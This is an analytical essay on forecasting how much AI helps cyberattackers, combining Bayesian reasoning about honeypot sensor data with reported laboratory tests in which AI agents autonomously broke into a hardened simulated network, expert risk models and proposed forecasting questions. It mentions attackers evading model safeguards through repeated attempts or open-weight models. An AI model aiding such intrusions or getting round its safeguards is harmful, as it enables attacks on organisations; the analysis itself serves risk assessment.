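Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Let "substantial uplift" mean that attackers achieve at least twice as many break-ins as they would have without AI, and suppose a forecaster gives this a 40% probability. Sensors then record a doubling of agent sessions. The forecaster thinks a doubling was 80% likely if there is substantial uplift and 50% likely if there isn't. All these numbers are invented. The new probability is

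(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.32 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 52%

The doubling moves the forecast by only 12 percentage points because it would often have happened without any offensive uplift. Attackers might have switched tools, or news reports might have prompted curious people to try one.

If the doubling had not happened, the forecast would have fallen further, to 21%. That fall depends on the 80% figure, which assumes that the sensors would nearly always detect substantial uplift. Since sensors miss many targeted attacks, a forecaster might lower the 80% to 60%. A doubling would then raise the forecast to only 44%, and no doubling would lower it to 35%.

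Observing evidence that is four times as likely with uplift as without it would raise a 40% probability of uplift to about 73%. Only the ratio matters once the evidence is observed, so the evidence can be unlikely in both cases. Probabilities of 40% with uplift and 10% without it give the same result as 80% and 20%.

One candidate signal of uplift is a rise in break-ins at well-defended decoys. An operator could run fully patched servers with strong passwords and keep the set unchanged for two years. Suppose break-ins then rose several-fold, mostly in sessions with markers of agents, while other visitors' break-ins did not fall. Substitution would be a poor explanation because the total had risen. Publicity wouldn't explain the rise either, since being curious doesn't help a visitor break into a patched server. A leaked exploit still might, so the probability of seeing such a rise without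 uplift isn't zero. The operator should also check that the break-ins came from several independent attackers and involved different flaws.

Forecasters can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Suppose the number of exposed consoles also doubles, and the forecaster again uses 80% and 50%. Treating the two doublings as independent would raise the forecast to 63%. But if many more people are running ARTEX, more agent sessions will probably follow with or without uplift. The second doubling therefore adds little evidence once the forecaster has accounted for the first, and the forecast should stay close to 52%.

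### What laboratory tests add

Laboratory tests measure capability much more directly than sensors can. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports results from its hardest test so far. The test simulates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

Each model started on a machine with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but had no password for the company's Windows accounts. Its goal was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research division. It received no other guidance. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

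| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it to hold for much longer.

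Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% interval of 74% to 100% for the model's success rate on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other limits. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first compromising an outer machine. AISI also had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation.

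For a forecaster, Zero Energy's most important omission is active defenders. Its machines ran automated protection software, but it had no security team, and no human or AI responded to intrusions. In a monitored network, a longer attack gives defenders more chances to stop it. If defenders had a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would escape them about 20% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours about 1% of the time. The gap between the two Astra models could therefore be large against active defenders, even though both models solved every completed run.

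The 10% hourly figure is only an illustration, and an agent that knew it was being watched might act more quietly. Still, Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research in which even modest improvements in detection sharply reduced attackers' chances of success. A forecaster would learn more from a test with active defenders than from another dozen runs without them.

The simulation may also have been harder to attack than a real company in some respects, because it had no real users to deceive and no old, forgotten systems. AISI notes that better harnesses, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. It's therefore unclear whether 100% is too high or too low for real networks of similar size.

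*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports more mixed results for attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both evaluations show a sharp improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but they differ on how close GPT-6 Astra is to reliable success.

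Neither result measures uplift. AISI did not test how much the models could help a human attacker, and it switched off their safeguards, which attackers face when they use the public version of Astra. According to OpenAI, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can try repeatedly, but has to get past the safeguards many times if the attack needs many forbidden steps.

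Many attackers avoid the problem by using open-weight models, as ARTEX's users did. The December test is closer to a preview of what these attackers may be able to use once open models catch up. A forecaster should therefore allow for a delay of uncertain length between a laboratory result and its effect on attacks.

Running a $168 attack on each of the 4,107 addresses in the PaperCut operator's list would cost about $690,000. An attacker with a smaller budget would have to choose targets carefully and would be unlikely to pick an ordinary decoy. The uplift from the most capable models may therefore come first in targeted attacks, which internet sensors rarely record.

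### Forecasts and risk models from 2025 and 2026

The NCSC has published several forecasts, usually in verbal probabilities with set ranges. "Likely" means 55–75%, for example, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. In a 2025 assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, increasing the frequency and intensity of threats. In the same assessment, according to Tech Monitor, the NCSC expected the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation to shrink further.

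A newer forecast, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, runs to 2028. The agency expects that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The forecast draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Because some of that material is secret, outsiders can't tell how much weight sensor data received.

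These forecasts are also hard to score. "At scale" could mean a hundred victims or a million, and threats could become more frequent without AI. The forecast that the interval will shrink is the easiest to check, but only if the interval always starts from the same kind of event and every flaw is tracked for the same length of time.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes a November 2026 forecast by Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC. Officials based it on a publicly reported surge in the vulnerabilities that vendors were finding and fixing, including more than a thousand patches to the Linux kernel in one month. A patch removes a weakness from every machine that installs it, but it also shows attackers where to look on machines that don't. More patches could therefore lead to more break-ins or fewer, depending on how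 quickly users install them.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling* offers numbers for the whole chain. Its researchers, led by a team at SaferAI, modeled nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the procedure:

1. Estimate each factor for a world where attackers get negligible help from AI, using past incidents, reports from police and security companies, and expert review.
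2. Choose measurable indicators of AI capability. The cyber models use two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real vulnerabilities.
3. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task.
4. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times and multiply them together, which gives a distribution of total harm.

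In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the estimated harm. The researchers call the results illustrative and say that readers should not treat them as a forecast. Nine human experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. To cover more scenarios, the team also had a language model play five experts. For the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm was in places more than ten times the model's.

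The observed inputs are therefore past attacks and benchmark scores. Recorded agent sessions are not used to estimate uplift, although they could help where the experts were least certain. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Honeypots that group sessions by operator could at least narrow the estimates of how many attackers there are and how often each one attacks.

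Sensors could help with only three of the nine scenarios, though. Two begin with an exploit against an internet-facing application, which a honeypot can record. Another is denial of service, which can leave backscatter at a telescope. The other six involve phishing, stolen or purchased credentials, movement from office networks into industrial ones, or tailored malware.

The models also skip the adoption link, because they compare a world where AI gives attackers no real help with one where every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. If a fraction a of attackers adopt AI and the rest carry on as before, a rough correction is

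overall uplift = 1 + a × (uplift with full adoption − 1)

If full adoption of AI would triple the harm and 20% of attackers have adopted it, overall harm is 1.4 times the baseline. This assumes that adopters were typical attackers beforehand and that AI attracts no newcomers. Honeypot data could supply a lower bound on the share of attackers who have adopted AI if the analyst counts operators instead of sessions.

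### Early warning or late confirmation

The main argument for using sensors as early warning is speed. They record attempts as they happen, whereas victims may take months to discover a break-in and may never report it. GreyNoise, for instance, flagged one of the PaperCut operator's addresses eight weeks before the campaign. Sensors also keep recording when an attacker switches to another company's model and the first provider can no longer observe them.

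A sensor series would have been valuable in autumn 2026, when official statements seemed to conflict. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November there was still no rise in exploitation to match the surge in vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

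AI-assisted attacks may have increased while total exploitation stayed level, if attackers were mostly replacing older tools. Alternatively, total attacks may have been rising before anyone had enough reports to notice. A stable set of honeypots with markers chosen in advance might have distinguished between these explanations within weeks.

The first argument against forecasting from sensor data is that attempts come after capability and adoption, so evidence from those earlier stages can arrive sooner. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (May 2026) reported that a criminal group had used AI to write an exploit for an unknown flaw in a system administration tool. The group planned to attack many targets, but errors in its implementation probably interfered with the plan. Google told the vendor, which issued a patch. Investigators had evidence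 of both capability and adoption, so waiting for a surge at honeypots would only have delayed the warning.

Sensor data can also mislead when attackers change their habits. The NCSC calls current agent activity noisy and easy to detect but warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. Sensors could then record fewer attacks while the true number rose, and forecasters who relied on those counts would become more confident despite the growing danger.

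On balance, sensors give good early warning of indiscriminate attacks on widely used software, because those attacks reach decoys soon after they begin. They provide little reassurance about targeted attacks, for which laboratory tests and reports from model providers are likely to give earlier warning.

### Three forecasting questions

A forecasting question needs a measure that somebody will publish and a resolution rule that leaves little room for dispute. The three questions below cover attempts, the speed of exploitation, and serious incidents. Their thresholds are starting points, and the second question requires an operator to agree in advance to run the analysis.

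| Question | Source | Resolution date | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will at least 160 addresses running agentic attack frameworks contact Shadowserver's honeypots on 10–24 May 2027? | Shadowserver's published data or a written statement from it | 30 June 2027 | Count each address once, and only the 15 frameworks in the November 2026 report. Void if no count is available. |
| Will attackers try to exploit at least 1.5 times as large a share of newly patched flaws within 30 days in January–March 2027 as in the same months of 2026? | Stored traffic from one honeypot operator | 31 July 2027 | Use the same sensors and list of products, and only signatures written within 90 days of each patch. Leave flaws attacked before the patch out of both years, and count an attempt only if it came before any public exploit. |
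| Will the NCSC's 2027 annual review report at least 50% more nationally significant incidents than its 2026 review? | The two reviews | 31 December 2027 | Use the totals as first published. Void if either total is missing or the definition changes. |

The first question is whether the "more than 80" addresses of November 2026 will roughly double. It could resolve yes because one person deployed a hundred copies of a framework, because ordinary scanners were running on the same servers, or because Shadowserver had added honeypots. It could resolve no despite a real increase if operators hid their consoles or moved to frameworks outside the original 15. Keeping the list of frameworks fixed prevents new fingerprints from creating a false rise, but makes a false fall more likely as the listed tools fall out of use.

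The second question is closest to measuring how quickly attackers turn patches into exploits, but chance could still produce a yes. If each year's sample contains 200 flaws and attackers' true rate is 10% in both years, the 2027 share will reach 1.5 times the 2026 share about one time in ten. With 800 flaws a year, that happens less than 1% of the time. A burst of broken AI-written exploits could also produce a yes without any increase in successful attacks. And if researchers used AI to publish exploits sooner, fewer attacks would come before a public exploit, so the answer could be no even if attackers had become faster.

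The third question comes closest to measuring harm, but the total includes incidents that didn't involve AI, so a war or a new reporting law could push it over the threshold. A "no" answer could be equally misleading, because if defenders used AI to fix weaknesses faster, the number of incidents could stay level while attackers achieved twice as much as they would have with their old tools.

The combination of answers is more informative than any one of them. A yes to the first question and a no to the third would fit substitution, though stronger defenses could produce the same pattern. Before the answers arrive, forecasters should write down how likely they think each combination is with and without substantial uplift. For the third question alone, a forecaster might start with a 40% probability of substantial uplift, then write down a 70% chance of a yes if there is uplift and a 35% chance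 if there isn't. That forecaster has committed to moving to 57% after a yes and 24% after a no.
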